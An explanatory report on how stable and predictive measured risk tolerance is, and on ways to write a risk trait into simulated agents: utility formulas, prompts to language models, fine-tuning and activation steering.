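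Both preferences change slowly, and Salamanca regards them as practically constant for a few years, but not indefinitely. In a simulation based on the Dutch estimates, using risk-aversion scores more than four years old gave a detectably wrong estimate of how much risk aversion affects behaviour.

### What moves risk tolerance

Average risk tolerance changes with age. Schurer found that willingness to take risks in Germany falls between adolescence and 40, and Salamanca found that risk aversion in the Netherlands rises steeply with age and peaks at around 75.

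People's risk aversion also changes for reasons that age and income do not explain. In Salamanca's main estimate, the lasting part of these changes in a typical year is about 0.22 standard deviations, up for some people and down for others (a variance of 0.048, when the variance of the risk-aversion scores is 1).

Studies have found opposite effects of disasters and crises on people's willingness to take risks. *On the Stability of Risk Preferences* (Adema, Nikolka and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people became less willing after health problems, a recession and a natural disaster in Thailand, and more willing after an earthquake in Japan and after exposure to violence.

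Their own study of the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that the choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. They surveyed 303 students in Czechia, India, Mexico and Spain in 2019 and again in December 2020 or January 2021. The students rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and decided how much of a possible €100 prize to invest in a gamble with equal chances of returning 2.5 times the investment or nothing.

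| Measure | Before | During | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating (0–10) | 5.98 | 5.59 | −0.19 |
| Amount invested (of €100) | €41.90 | €48.40 | +0.24 |

The same students rated themselves as more cautious but invested more in the gamble. Adema and colleagues suggest that the self-rating covers many kinds of risk, including risks to health, while the gamble involves only money and has known odds. The self-rating fell most among women aged 20 or younger, and investment rose most among men aged 21 or older.

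The study had no comparison group that escaped the pandemic, so it cannot separate the pandemic's effect from other changes over the same period, such as the students getting older. The fall in self-ratings agrees with larger German surveys, which found a modest decline, especially among people who had lost a lot of money or were already ill. Those surveys did not include a gamble for real money, so they can't confirm the increase in investment.

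Risk tolerance may also change from day to day. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) used daily measurements from 2,266 people during 2020. Risk aversion and patience both varied with the daily change in COVID-19 hospitalisations. A yearly survey would miss such changes, and comparisons between whole survey waves in the study suggested stability.

Other effects last longer. *Persistence of individual and social preferences in rural settings* (Castillo and Hernandez) reports a shift in risk tolerance that lasted two years among the heads of 1,262 small farming households, who were interviewed in four waves between 2019 and 2022. Personal events may also change risk tolerance. Bokern (2023) found that recently divorced people took less risk in paid tasks and new parents took more, though people who divorce or have children may have differed from others beforehand.

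Stress, emotion and tiredness can change choices for minutes or hours, but the effect can be small. *Challenges in Research on Preferences and Personality Traits* (Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch, 2017) describes a laboratory experiment on patience by Lindner and Rose. Most people's preferences were similar with and without time pressure, although people were less impatient when they had to hurry.

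### A preference as a distribution

Schildberg-Hörisch's view of a risk preference as a distribution fits these findings. Ageing or a severe crisis can shift the mean, while temporary states make choices vary around it. A usually bold person can therefore be cautious for a day or become permanently more cautious.

Suppose that people's long-run means on a 0-to-10 scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, and that one person's answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.2. The share of the differences in a single day's answers that comes from lasting differences between people is

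1.5² / (1.5² + 1.2²) = 2.25 / 3.69 = 0.61

This happens to equal the average reliability of self-ratings in the previous section. If researchers average each person's answers over five unrelated days, the day-to-day variance shrinks to a fifth and the share rises to 0.89.

The framework allows for both persistence and change, so almost any change in behaviour would fit it until researchers measure how much each person varies and why. Stigler and Becker assumed constant tastes to avoid this problem.

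### Traits and situations

Psychologists had a similar argument about personality decades earlier. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel challenged the idea that broad traits explain much of what people do. Someone who is honest in one situation may cheat in another. Meier and Sprenger cite Mischel's conclusion that correlations between a person's behaviour in slightly different situations rarely exceed 0.2 to 0.3. If that is right, predictions of what someone will do next based on a single trait score will often be wrong.

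A low correlation does not prove that the trait is unstable. Meier and Sprenger point out that smoking and borrowing both depend on patience but also on other things, so they could correlate weakly even if nobody's patience ever changed.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein (not the Epstein who modelled rebellion) replied to Mischel in 1979 that single acts are as unreliable as single test questions. Epstein had people record their feelings and behaviour every day and found that one day was a poor guide to another, but that averages over many days were very consistent. The reason is the same as in the example of the five days. If single acts correlate at *r*, the average of *n* acts correlates with the average of another *n* acts at

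nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If single acts correlate with each other at r = 0.2, the average of 20 acts has a reliability of 4/4.8 = 0.83. But that average correlates with one further act at only 0.41, and recording more acts could not raise this correlation above √0.2 = 0.45. An averaged trait score is therefore much more useful for predicting how someone behaves in general than for predicting a particular decision.

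Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that averaging behaviour over many days mostly shows that people behave consistently in the same kind of situation. In their data, people's behaviour in one kind of situation still correlated only weakly with their behaviour in another.

William Fleeson's account of traits allows for both stable differences between people and variation in each person's behaviour. In his 2001 research, people reported several times a day how they had just been behaving, such as how talkative they had been. Most people were quite introverted at some times and quite extraverted at others, but each person's average was very similar from week to week. For Fleeson, a trait is the distribution of these states, and an extravert is someone who acts in an extraverted way more often. Schildberg-Hörisch likewise treats a person's risk preference as a distribution.

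Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that much of the variation around a person's average is itself stable. They drew on records of how children at a summer camp reacted when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. Two children could be equally aggressive on average, but one might lash out mainly at other children and the other mainly at adults. Many children repeated their own pattern over the summer. Mischel and Shoda described these patterns as "if–then" rules, such as "if an adult warns this child, then the child becomes aggressive".

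The same idea applies to risk. Suppose Dana invests boldly but is very careful about health, while Emil is moderate about both. The table shows how much risk each accepts, from 0 to 10, in two different years.

| | Money, year 1 | Health, year 1 | Money, year 2 | Health, year 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Emil | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A profile with one number gives both of them a 5. That is right for Emil, but it makes Dana too cautious with money and too careless about health. Dana's behaviour is inconsistent between situations, but two rules predict it perfectly: take risks with money and avoid them with health.

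Such rules require more data. If a survey has room for 20 questions about risk and the answers correlate at 0.2, a single score from all 20 has a reliability of 0.83. If the researcher divides the questions among five areas of life, each score uses only four answers and its reliability falls to 0.50, unless answers about the same area correlate above 0.2. Separate scores are worth having when people differ a lot between areas, as Dana does, and the survey asks enough about each area to measure those differences.

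## How well does a person's measured risk tolerance predict what they do?

A person's measured risk tolerance predicts their behaviour only weakly. In the laboratory, a model fitted to someone's lottery choices gets about three quarters of their later lottery choices right, but predicting that they will choose as most people do is almost as accurate. Outside the laboratory, correlations between risk tolerance and behaviour are mostly below 0.2. This limits how much the trait can improve a simulation, because even an agent that acts on its risk tolerance perfectly cannot rank people better than the trait itself does.

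### Fitting a model to one person's choices

Researchers start from a formula for how people choose when they predict choices between lotteries. A leading formula is cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. Its parameters describe how strongly a person responds to larger amounts, how much more they care about losses than gains, and how they distort probabilities. Another parameter describes how consistently they choose the option they value more.

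A simplified version with two parameters shows how the fitting works. Suppose a person values an amount of money x at x^α. The lower α is, the less a large prize adds to a moderate one, and the more risk averse the person is. If V(A) and V(B) are the values of two options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × (V(A) − V(B))))

Here θ measures consistency. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a high θ they nearly always take the option they value more. The table shows a choice between a guaranteed 40 and a 50% chance of 100, with θ = 0.3.

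| α | Value of the certain 40 | Value of the gamble | Probability of taking the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 0.24 |

If the person takes the 40, that choice is evidence for α = 0.5, which made it more probable. For each set of parameter values, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of all the person's choices, then keeps the set with the largest product. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, describe the goal as finding parameters that correspond to stable underlying risk preferences. To test whether the parameters do correspond to stable preferences, a researcher uses those estimated from one session to predict the same person's choices in a later one.

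### The same lotteries two weeks later

Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, ran this test on data from 142 people in Berlin. Each person chose one lottery from each of 91 pairs, then chose again from the same pairs about two weeks later. The outcomes ranged from losing 100 units of money to winning 100, and each person's payment depended partly on one randomly selected lottery.

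In 87 of the 91 pairs, the majority preferred the same lottery both times, but the average person changed their choice on about 29% of the pairs. In more than half of the pairs, over 30% of people switched.

Random choice alone could make many people switch lotteries while the group's overall split stays about the same. Suppose everyone chooses lottery A over lottery B with the same probability p, independently each time. The share of people who switch between two choices is then 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.5, half of them switch, yet the group still splits about evenly both times. Real people switched less often than this formula predicts, especially on evenly split pairs, so some must have had a lasting preference for A and others for B.

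Those lasting differences were of little help in predicting single choices:

| Prediction for the second session | Correct |
|---|---|
| Each person repeats their first choice | about 71% |
| Everyone makes the majority choice | about 72% |
| Prospect theory, fitted to each person | 73% |
| Kovalenko and colleagues' own model, fitted to each person | 74% |

The first figure follows from people switching 29% of their choices. The second is an estimate based on how often people agreed with the majority, which was 76% of the time in one group of 103 people and 61% in another of 39. Kovalenko and colleagues' own model adds a term for strong aversion to large losses. Knowing a person's fitted parameters improved on the majority choice by only one or two percentage points.

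Much of this is due to the lotteries used. Some pairs contained an option that almost everybody preferred, and a trait can only improve predictions where people choose differently. With closer choices, there would be more variation for the trait to explain, although overall accuracy would probably be lower.

People also differed in how predictable they were. The group of 39, who agreed with the majority less often, chose much less consistently (θ of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the others). An agent with the right risk aversion but the wrong consistency would still behave unlike the person it represents.

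Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, found clearer support for individual parameters. They also tested people twice, one week apart, and all the parameters of prospect theory correlated between the sessions. Parameters fitted to each person predicted choices better than one fixed set for everyone, and better than simple rules of thumb.

*Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014) reanalysed the same data, which included 138 lottery choices per session from each of 64 people. It scored predictions by deviance, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the choices people made. Random guessing would score 191. With a rival of prospect theory, the parameters of a typical group member reduced the deviance to 151, and each person's own parameters reduced it to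 146. Knowing the individual therefore accounted for 5 of the 45 points of improvement over guessing, and knowing how people choose in general accounted for the rest.

Most surveys have room for far fewer than 138 lotteries. When Scheibehenne and Pachur used only about 14 choices per person, pulling each person's estimates towards the group average made predictions about 4% more accurate. With all 138 choices, it made almost no difference by the same measure.

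### How much better could the predictions get?

Kovalenko and colleagues argue that predictions cannot improve much, because choice is partly random. If someone takes an option with a probability of 0.75 each time, even a forecaster who knows that probability will be right only 75% of the time. The probabilities in their fitted model implied an average accuracy of 75%, and its actual accuracy was 74%. Under the model, the chance of predicting more than 85% of a typical participant's choices was under 3%.

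This argument relies on the model's own probabilities, and a better model might find a pattern in choices that this one treats as random. The rate at which people switched between sessions gives a limit that does not depend on the model. If people took their preferred option 82.4% of the time, independently in each session, they would switch on 2 × 0.824 × 0.176 = 29% of pairs, as they did. Someone who knew everyone's preferences exactly would then predict 82% of their choices correctly. The limit is lower if people feel more strongly about some pairs than others. Better models could therefore gain at most about eight percentage points on these lotteries.

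### From lotteries to everyday behaviour

Self-ratings tend to predict everyday behaviour better than lottery choices do. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) compared several measures by how well they explained who owned shares, who smoked and which occupations people chose. A single question about willingness to take risks in general was the best all-round predictor, although the best predictor of a particular behaviour was usually a question about risk in the same area of life. In an earlier version, Dohmen and colleagues (2005) found that the general question predicted every behaviour they examined, while a standard lottery measure did not.

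Lottery scores may still help predict financial behaviour. In *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, parameters from choice tasks correlated well with the financial decisions people reported, but hardly at all with their decisions in other important areas of life. So a lottery score is a more reasonable basis for simulating an investor than a driver.

These findings mostly concern what people say they do. Mata and colleagues found few studies that compared risk preference with objective records. In those studies, people's ratings of themselves, or ratings by others who knew them, predicted teenage pregnancy, drug use and financial security, even after accounting for intelligence and social background. But some of these studies measured related traits rather than risk preference itself.

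### What prudence and temperance add

Risk aversion may also be the wrong trait for predicting some behaviours. Schneider and Sutter tested this with 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 at four German schools. Each pupil made 18 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. From these choices, they estimated a curve u(x) for each pupil, showing how much the pupil values each amount of money x. The pupils then answered questions about their everyday behaviour, and Schneider and Sutter combined the answers into 11 scores.

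Three traits correspond to different features of the curve. In the formulas, u′ is its slope, u″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and so on:

- Risk aversion is −u″/u′.
- Prudence is u‴/u′.
- Temperance is −u⁗/u′.

Prudence and temperance are known as higher-order risk preferences because they depend on these further derivatives. One of the choices in the study illustrates prudence. Each lottery has four equally likely outcomes:

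| Lottery | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| First | 30, 70, 100, 100 |
| Second | 50, 50, 80, 120 |

Two lotteries each give an even chance of 50 or 100, with an extra even chance of winning or losing 20 attached to one of those outcomes. The first adds the extra risk to the 50 and the second adds it to the 100. Both have an average of 75 and the same variance. A prudent person prefers the second, because they would rather bear the extra risk when they have more money. When there are two extra risks, a temperate person would rather have one attached to each outcome than both attached to the same one.

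The next table gives some of the results. Each figure is the difference in behaviour, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the trait. Schneider and Sutter adjusted for age, sex, reasoning ability, impatience and other background factors. The risk aversion figures use a simple lottery score on its own, while the prudence and temperance figures come from a model that includes all three traits.

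| Behaviour | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance | Self-rated risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone addiction | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Unhealthy behaviour | −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Risky investment | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Short-term prevention | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Long-term prevention | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| Cautious planning | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

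Prevention can be short-term, such as packing food for a journey, or long-term, such as working for good grades to keep career options open. Prudent pupils were less likely to behave unhealthily, but a researcher with only the pupils' risk-aversion scores would conclude that attitudes to risk have nothing to do with unhealthy behaviour.

Schneider and Sutter found a statistically detectable link between the self-rating and six of the 11 behaviours, though some of these links met only a lenient standard. The simple lottery score for risk aversion was linked to four. The self-rating may predict more behaviours because a general question about risk seems to capture more than risk aversion. The self-rating had a correlation of −0.27 with both the risk-aversion score and a simple measure of prudence.

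A pupil who likes to appear daring might exaggerate both the self-rating and the risky behaviour, which would inflate the link between them. This affects prudence less, because its score comes from lottery choices. A separate test also gives some support for prudence. Pupils who made more prudent choices in three tasks like the one above reported less unhealthy behaviour and less smartphone addiction, although these links were only about half as strong. The evidence for temperance is weaker. Temperance had a correlation of 0.87 with risk aversion, and both scores come from the same 18 choices, so the data can barely separate the two traits.

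### How much a weak correlation helps

The figures in the table can serve as rough correlations. If a trait and a behaviour both follow bell curves and correlate at r, then the person with the higher trait score is also the one with more of the behaviour in this share of pairs:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation | Variance explained | Correct pick from two people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.2% | 51% |
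| 0.16 | 2.6% | 55% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |

The correlation between self-rated risk tolerance and risky investment is about 0.14. Someone who used the self-rating to guess which of two pupils was the bolder investor would be right about 54% of the time. Adding more traits helps only a little, since risk aversion, prudence and temperance together explain at most about 4% of the variance in any of the 11 behaviours.

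A small advantage in prediction can still be useful when it applies to many people. With a correlation of 0.16, the 20% of people with the highest trait scores average 0.22 standard deviations above the mean in the behaviour. A company that approached those people first would do slightly better than one that chose at random.

For predicting exact behaviour, an agent can follow its trait too closely. Suppose a simulated person who scores two standard deviations above average on risk tolerance also behaves two standard deviations more boldly than average. If the real correlation is 0.16, the typical error of such agents (the square root of the average squared error) is

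√(2 × (1 − 0.16)) = 1.30 standard deviations

Predicting average behaviour for everyone gives an error of 1 standard deviation. The error is smallest when each agent's behaviour is only 16% as extreme as its trait score, but even then it falls only to √(1 − 0.16²) = 0.99. An agent whose behaviour fully matches its trait score would predict exact behaviour worse than an agent without the trait, although it would rank people just as well as the 16% version.

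### A weak influence or a bad measure?

Weak correlations could mean that risk tolerance has little influence on behaviour, or that researchers measure it badly. Random measurement error lowers a correlation, and dividing the correlation by √(reliability of the trait score × reliability of the behaviour score) corrects for this.

The average reliabilities from the earlier section are 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.25 for tasks and 0.60 for reports of risky behaviour. They come from other populations and measures, so the results are only rough. For risky investment, the correlation with the self-rating rises from 0.14 to

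0.14 / √(0.61 × 0.60) = 0.23

and the correlation with lottery risk aversion rises in size from 0.06 to about 0.15. Even with perfect measurement, the self-rating would pick the bolder investor only about 57% of the time.

Lottery scores are also hard to interpret because, in prospect theory, a person who responds weakly to larger amounts makes many of the same choices as a person who chooses inconsistently. Scheibehenne and Pachur found a correlation of −0.92 between the group estimates of sensitivity to amounts and consistency of choice. The model can therefore predict choices well and still give a misleading score for either parameter, and collecting more choices may not solve this.

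The results on prudence, and the success of questions about a specific area of life, show that some studies measured the wrong attitude for the behaviour in question. Choosing a better one can raise a correlation from near zero to about 0.15. Bad measurement is therefore a good explanation for the studies that found no link, but it does not explain why the correlations are still weak when the attitude is better chosen. People also smoke, save and invest for reasons unrelated to risk, such as habit, income and what their friends do, and better measures of risk tolerance would not capture those.

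Better data on behaviour could change the balance between the two explanations. Mata and colleagues point out that long-running surveys such as the German household panel lack both reliable risk tasks and objective outcomes, such as credit reports or drug tests. Until researchers have both for the same people, they cannot tell how much of the weak link between measured risk tolerance and behaviour comes from people misreporting what they do.

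## How is a trait written into a simulated agent?

A researcher can write a trait into an agent as a number in a formula, as text in a language model's prompt, or as a change to the language model itself. A number in a formula determines every choice, apart from any random noise. With text, the researcher sets only the wording, and the model determines how it affects each choice. Changing the model takes more effort, but the trait then depends less on how the model interprets a description.

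### A number in a utility function

Simulated agents in economics usually have a utility function, a formula that converts each amount of money into a value. The agent picks the option with the highest average value. A widely used formula with one number for risk aversion is

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

Here x is the amount of money and r is the agent's risk aversion. When r = 0, the value equals x. Raising r works like lowering α in the previous section, so a large prize becomes less attractive.

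Suppose an agent must choose between a certain $30 and a 50% chance of $100. At r = 0.5, the $30 has a value of 2√30 ≈ 10.95 and the gamble has an average value of 0.5 × 2√100 = 10, so the agent takes the $30. A certain $25 would also have a value of 10, so the gamble is worth $25 to this agent. For any r below 1, the gamble is worth 100 × 0.5^(1/(1 − r)) dollars.

| Risk aversion r | What the gamble is worth | Choice |
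|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | gamble |
| 0.3 | $37 | gamble |
| 0.42 | $30 | almost indifferent |
| 0.5 | $25 | certain $30 |

The example needs r below 1. At r = 1 or above, winning nothing has a value of minus infinity, so the agent would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing.

The modeller also has to decide what x includes. If the agent with r = 0.5 has $1,000 in savings and x is its total wealth, the same gamble is worth about $49 and the agent takes it. A value of r estimated from winnings alone therefore gives the wrong behaviour in a model that uses total wealth.

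The formula also assumes that doubling every amount never changes the agent's choice, which is why economists call it constant relative risk aversion. The single parameter r sets the agent's prudence and temperance as well as its risk aversion, so the modeller cannot make one agent more prudent than another with the same risk aversion.

Some simulations give every agent the same risk aversion. *S²-MAS* (2026), a framework for simulating whole societies, compares its agents with a rational benchmark in which risk aversion, r, is 2 for every household, although the households differ in income and cash. Market simulations more often let risk aversion vary between traders. *Emergence from Emergence* (2025) includes a widely used type of trader that varies in risk aversion and time horizon, and compares its own model with a version in which every trader has the population's average traits.

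### Adding noise

An agent that follows only the formula always makes the same choice between the same options, unlike real people. Modellers therefore add a choice rule, such as the one in the previous section, where θ measures how consistently the agent takes the option it values more. With θ = 0.3, the agent with r = 0.3 takes the $100 gamble 68% of the time, and the one with r = 0.5 takes it 43% of the time.

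Noise can also make the more risk-averse agent take more risks. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) gives the example of Anne, whose r is 0.8, and Bob, whose r is 0.3 and whose choices are noisier. The table shows how often each chooses a guaranteed amount over a gamble with two equally likely outcomes.

| Certain amount | Gamble | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% |
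| $24 | $12 or $36 | 62% | 65% |

The second choice is the first with every amount tripled, yet Bob now chooses the safe option more often than Anne. Tripling the amounts multiplies the difference in value between the options by 3^(1 − r), which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. The noise stays the same size, so it now affects Bob's choices much less. Sung and Wincelberg prove that this utility function produces such reversals for some lotteries, whatever each person's noise level. A modeller who estimates r from small gambles and then simulates large investments could therefore rank the agents wrongly.

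As one remedy, Apesteguia and Ballester proposed in 2018 drawing a new r for each choice from the agent's distribution. This fits Schildberg-Hörisch's view of a risk preference as a distribution. However, if every r in the distribution is above 0, the agent never picks the riskier of two options with the same average payoff, although real people sometimes do. Sung and Wincelberg instead recommend other utility functions, such as a mixture of two curves of the kind above.

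### Losses and probabilities

Prospect theory replaces r with several numbers. Gains have the value x^α, and losses have the value −λ(−x)^β, where λ is loss aversion. The agent also replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1 − p)^φ)^(1/φ)

Tversky and Kahneman's estimates are α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. An agent with these values refuses an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, because the gain is worth 14.0 and the loss −17.1, but it would accept if λ were 1.

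If φ is 0.6, the agent treats a 5% chance as 13% and an 80% chance as 60%. It therefore prefers a 5% chance of $100 to a certain $5, but prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. No single value of r produces both choices, because an agent with r above 0 always prefers the certain $5. The prospect-theory agent takes the risk in one case and avoids it in the other with the same parameters.

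### Text for a language model

A language model has no setting for r, so the researcher has to describe the trait in words. The table gives a short example of each common way to do this.

| Form | Example | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "You are a risk-averse person." | How cautious the person is |
| Numeric score | "Your willingness to take risks is 7 out of 10." | How a 7 behaves differently from a 6 |
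| Attitude and intention | "I hate losing money, so I plan to keep my savings in the bank." | Whether the caution extends to health or driving |
| Biography | "Hassan is a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who follows the stock market." | Whether Hassan likes risk at all |
| Survey answers | "Question: $30 for certain or a 50% chance of $100? Answer: $30." | What attitude lies behind the answers |

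Researchers often expand a trait label into a role. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) wrote five cautious roles, including a retiree on a fixed income and a parent saving for a child's college fees, and five bold ones, including a venture capitalist and a start-up founder. Using several roles for each trait averages out the effect of any one wording. But such roles mix the trait with the person's circumstances. A retiree may act cautiously because they cannot afford to lose money, even if their attitude to risk is ordinary.

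A biography leaves the most for the model to infer. For *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) had a language model write 400 biographies. Hassan's full biography mentions hackathons, desert hikes, calligraphy and moderately conservative politics, but does not state Hassan's risk tolerance. When asked to classify each person, Llama 3 8B labelled 94.5% of the women as risk averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. Studies of real people also find women more cautious on average, but this classification leaves almost no differences among the women. An agent built from a biography may therefore have a risk tolerance based on a stereotype.

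Researchers can base an agent on a real person by giving it that person's survey answers. To build their digital twins, Toubia and colleagues combined the questionnaire with each participant's responses into a record of every question the person saw, the options and the answer. A program then turned the record into text. The twins receive the raw answers to the questions about risk, not the risk-aversion score calculated from them. Replacing the full text with a summary made little difference to the twins' average accuracy.

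If an agent's profile omits risk tolerance, the agent takes on the model's default risk preferences. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models from 2025 and 2026. With prizes of $10, the models often treated a lottery as a maths problem and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Differences between models appeared only when the stakes reached about $1,000. Given a choice between a certain $30,000 and a 1% chance of $10 million, Grok 4.20 recommended the gamble, while Claude Opus 5 recommended the certain payment. Two simulations with identical profiles could therefore give different results if they run on different models.

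### How fine-tuning works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the answers are. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the same rule to model noisy human choices. In the choice rule above, the model's scores replace the values, and 1/τ replaces θ. If the model's internal workings are open, a researcher can read the strength of a preference directly from the scores instead of estimating it from many choices, as is necessary with people.

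The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, which changes the weights slightly. Buchanan and Foster used fine-tuning to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen level of risk aversion. They assumed that the value of an investment is its expected return minus β times a measure of its risk. For each pair of investments, they calculated a target for the gap between the scores of the two answers, given β. They then adjusted the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the actual gap and the target.

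One version of the model was fine-tuned towards β = 0.0001 and another towards β = 0.0045. On pairs not seen in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both miss their targets by more than three standard errors, but they are much closer than the original model's 0.009. So fine-tuning can set a trait about as exactly as a formula does, at least for choices like those in the training data. A trait set this way also remains in place when the text changes, unlike one set by a persona prompt.

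### Comparing ways to shift a model's risk profile

Before trying to change any model, Wang and colleagues checked whether a utility function could describe its choices. They had six models with seven or eight billion weights choose between pairs of lotteries, fitted a wide range of utility functions to each model's choices, and tested the predictions on new pairs. The best function predicted 94% of the choices made by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those made by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compared with 50% for random guessing. A risk-aversion estimate for the DeepSeek model would therefore mean very little. More recent models may be easier to describe, since Fish and colleagues found that risk preferences become more coherent as models become more capable.

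Wang and colleagues then compared ways of changing the models' risk profile. The cautious roles lowered scores on a 13-question survey of financial risk tolerance, and the bold roles raised them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.6 without a role, 14.7 with the cautious roles and 42.2 with the bold ones. The DeepSeek model's scores changed much less, to 21.5 with the cautious roles and 31.4 with the bold ones.

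They also tried to make the models follow a particular utility function. Putting up to 40 example choices into the prompt did not help, however many examples they used. Fine-tuning worked much better. They tried two methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the answer that the target function chose.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer that answer to the rejected one, using the original model as a reference point.

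The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the target function's choices on new lotteries. The last column is below 100% because those choices include noise.

| Target | Supervised | DPO | Knowing the exact function |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.71 | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| r = 1 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| r = −5 (seeks risk) | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Prospect theory | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

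DPO was usually better, though not for every model and target. The results for roles and fine-tuning are hard to compare because one test was a survey and the other was a set of lotteries. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that roles shift behaviour roughly and fine-tuning shifts it more exactly. The fine-tuned models' answers changed most on financial risks and less on health or social risks, probably because the training lotteries all involved money.

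Liu and colleagues used DPO differently, to teach a model which attitude goes with which biography. Each training example contained a biography, a statement that matched it, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and one that did not. But they took the correct attitudes from a language model's classification of the biographies, so this kind of training can make an agent act more consistently on a stereotype without making it any more like a real person.

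### Fine-tuning on what people write

Researchers may have a person's writing but not their lottery choices. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn personality from writing. They used 2,467 personal essays, averaging about 770 words, whose writers were each classed as high or low on every Big Five trait, giving 32 possible profiles. They fine-tuned five models on the essays, then asked each model to take on every profile in turn, write an essay and then complete a personality questionnaire.

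Fine-tuning made the answers less variable, but no model reproduced more than three of the 32 profiles on all five traits. Random guessing would match one profile on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. Gemma-7B matched three before fine-tuning and two or fewer afterwards.

A model can do well on single traits and still match a person's whole profile poorly. If it gets each of five traits right 70% of the time, independently, it will get all five right only 17% of the time. This matters for an agent whose profile includes a full personality.

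Rajput and colleagues think the essays contain too few clues. The model classified one student as an extravert after she or he wrote about a wonderful night out, but the student also described living at home and having to account for every outing, and the essay was labelled introverted. Lottery choices are much more direct evidence of risk tolerance than essays are of personality, and Wang and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of question they had used for training. These two differences probably explain much of the gap in results.

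### Activation steering

Activation steering shifts a model's behaviour without changing either the prompt or the weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which it passes on to the next. The researcher finds a direction in these numbers that corresponds to the trait and adds some of it while the model is working:

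new activations = old activations + c × direction

The multiplier c sets how much the activations change, and a negative c changes them in the opposite direction. If a layer had only two activations, 2 and 1, and the direction were (0.6, −0.8), a multiplier of 5 would change them to 5 and −3.

To find a direction, researchers often compare pairs of texts that differ only in the trait. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with the trait of patience. The model processes a question offering $10 now or $100 in a week, once with the patient answer and once with the impatient one. The difference between the two sets of activations, averaged over 250 such samples, gives the direction.

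*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) compared three ways of finding a direction for risk in the model Gemma-2-9B. The first used the difference between words such as "gamble" and words such as "safety". The other two used the model's preferences between gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. One measured these preferences by the stated price the model would pay for each gamble. The other used 3,000 successive choices, each between the gamble the model had just chosen and a new one, so the preferred gambles appeared most often. Zhu and colleagues then used a regression to find which activations went with the preferred gambles.

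The direction derived from word pairs had little effect on the model's choices, while both directions derived from its preferences made it bolder or more cautious as intended. So a direction that represents talk about risk may not be the one that governs decisions. Choices responded most to changes in late layers, while ratings of how dangerous an activity is responded most to changes in earlier ones.

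Steering can also change more than willingness to gamble. When Zhu and colleagues steered the model towards risk, it described stealing a cable television connection as a fairly minor offence, but when they steered it towards caution, it answered that this was unethical. A researcher who means to raise only an agent's risk tolerance may therefore also make it more tolerant of dishonesty.

The main attraction of steering is that it gives finer control than the wording of a prompt. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) offered simulated people a choice between a certain 50 tokens of play money and an even chance of winning a prize that varied in size. In the original model, the simulated people switched to the gamble when the prize reached about 125 tokens. Adding "barely risky" to the prompt changed nothing, while "slightly risky"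 made them gamble for prizes of only 20 to 25. Steering at two different strengths moved the switching point to about 75 and to between 65 and 70.

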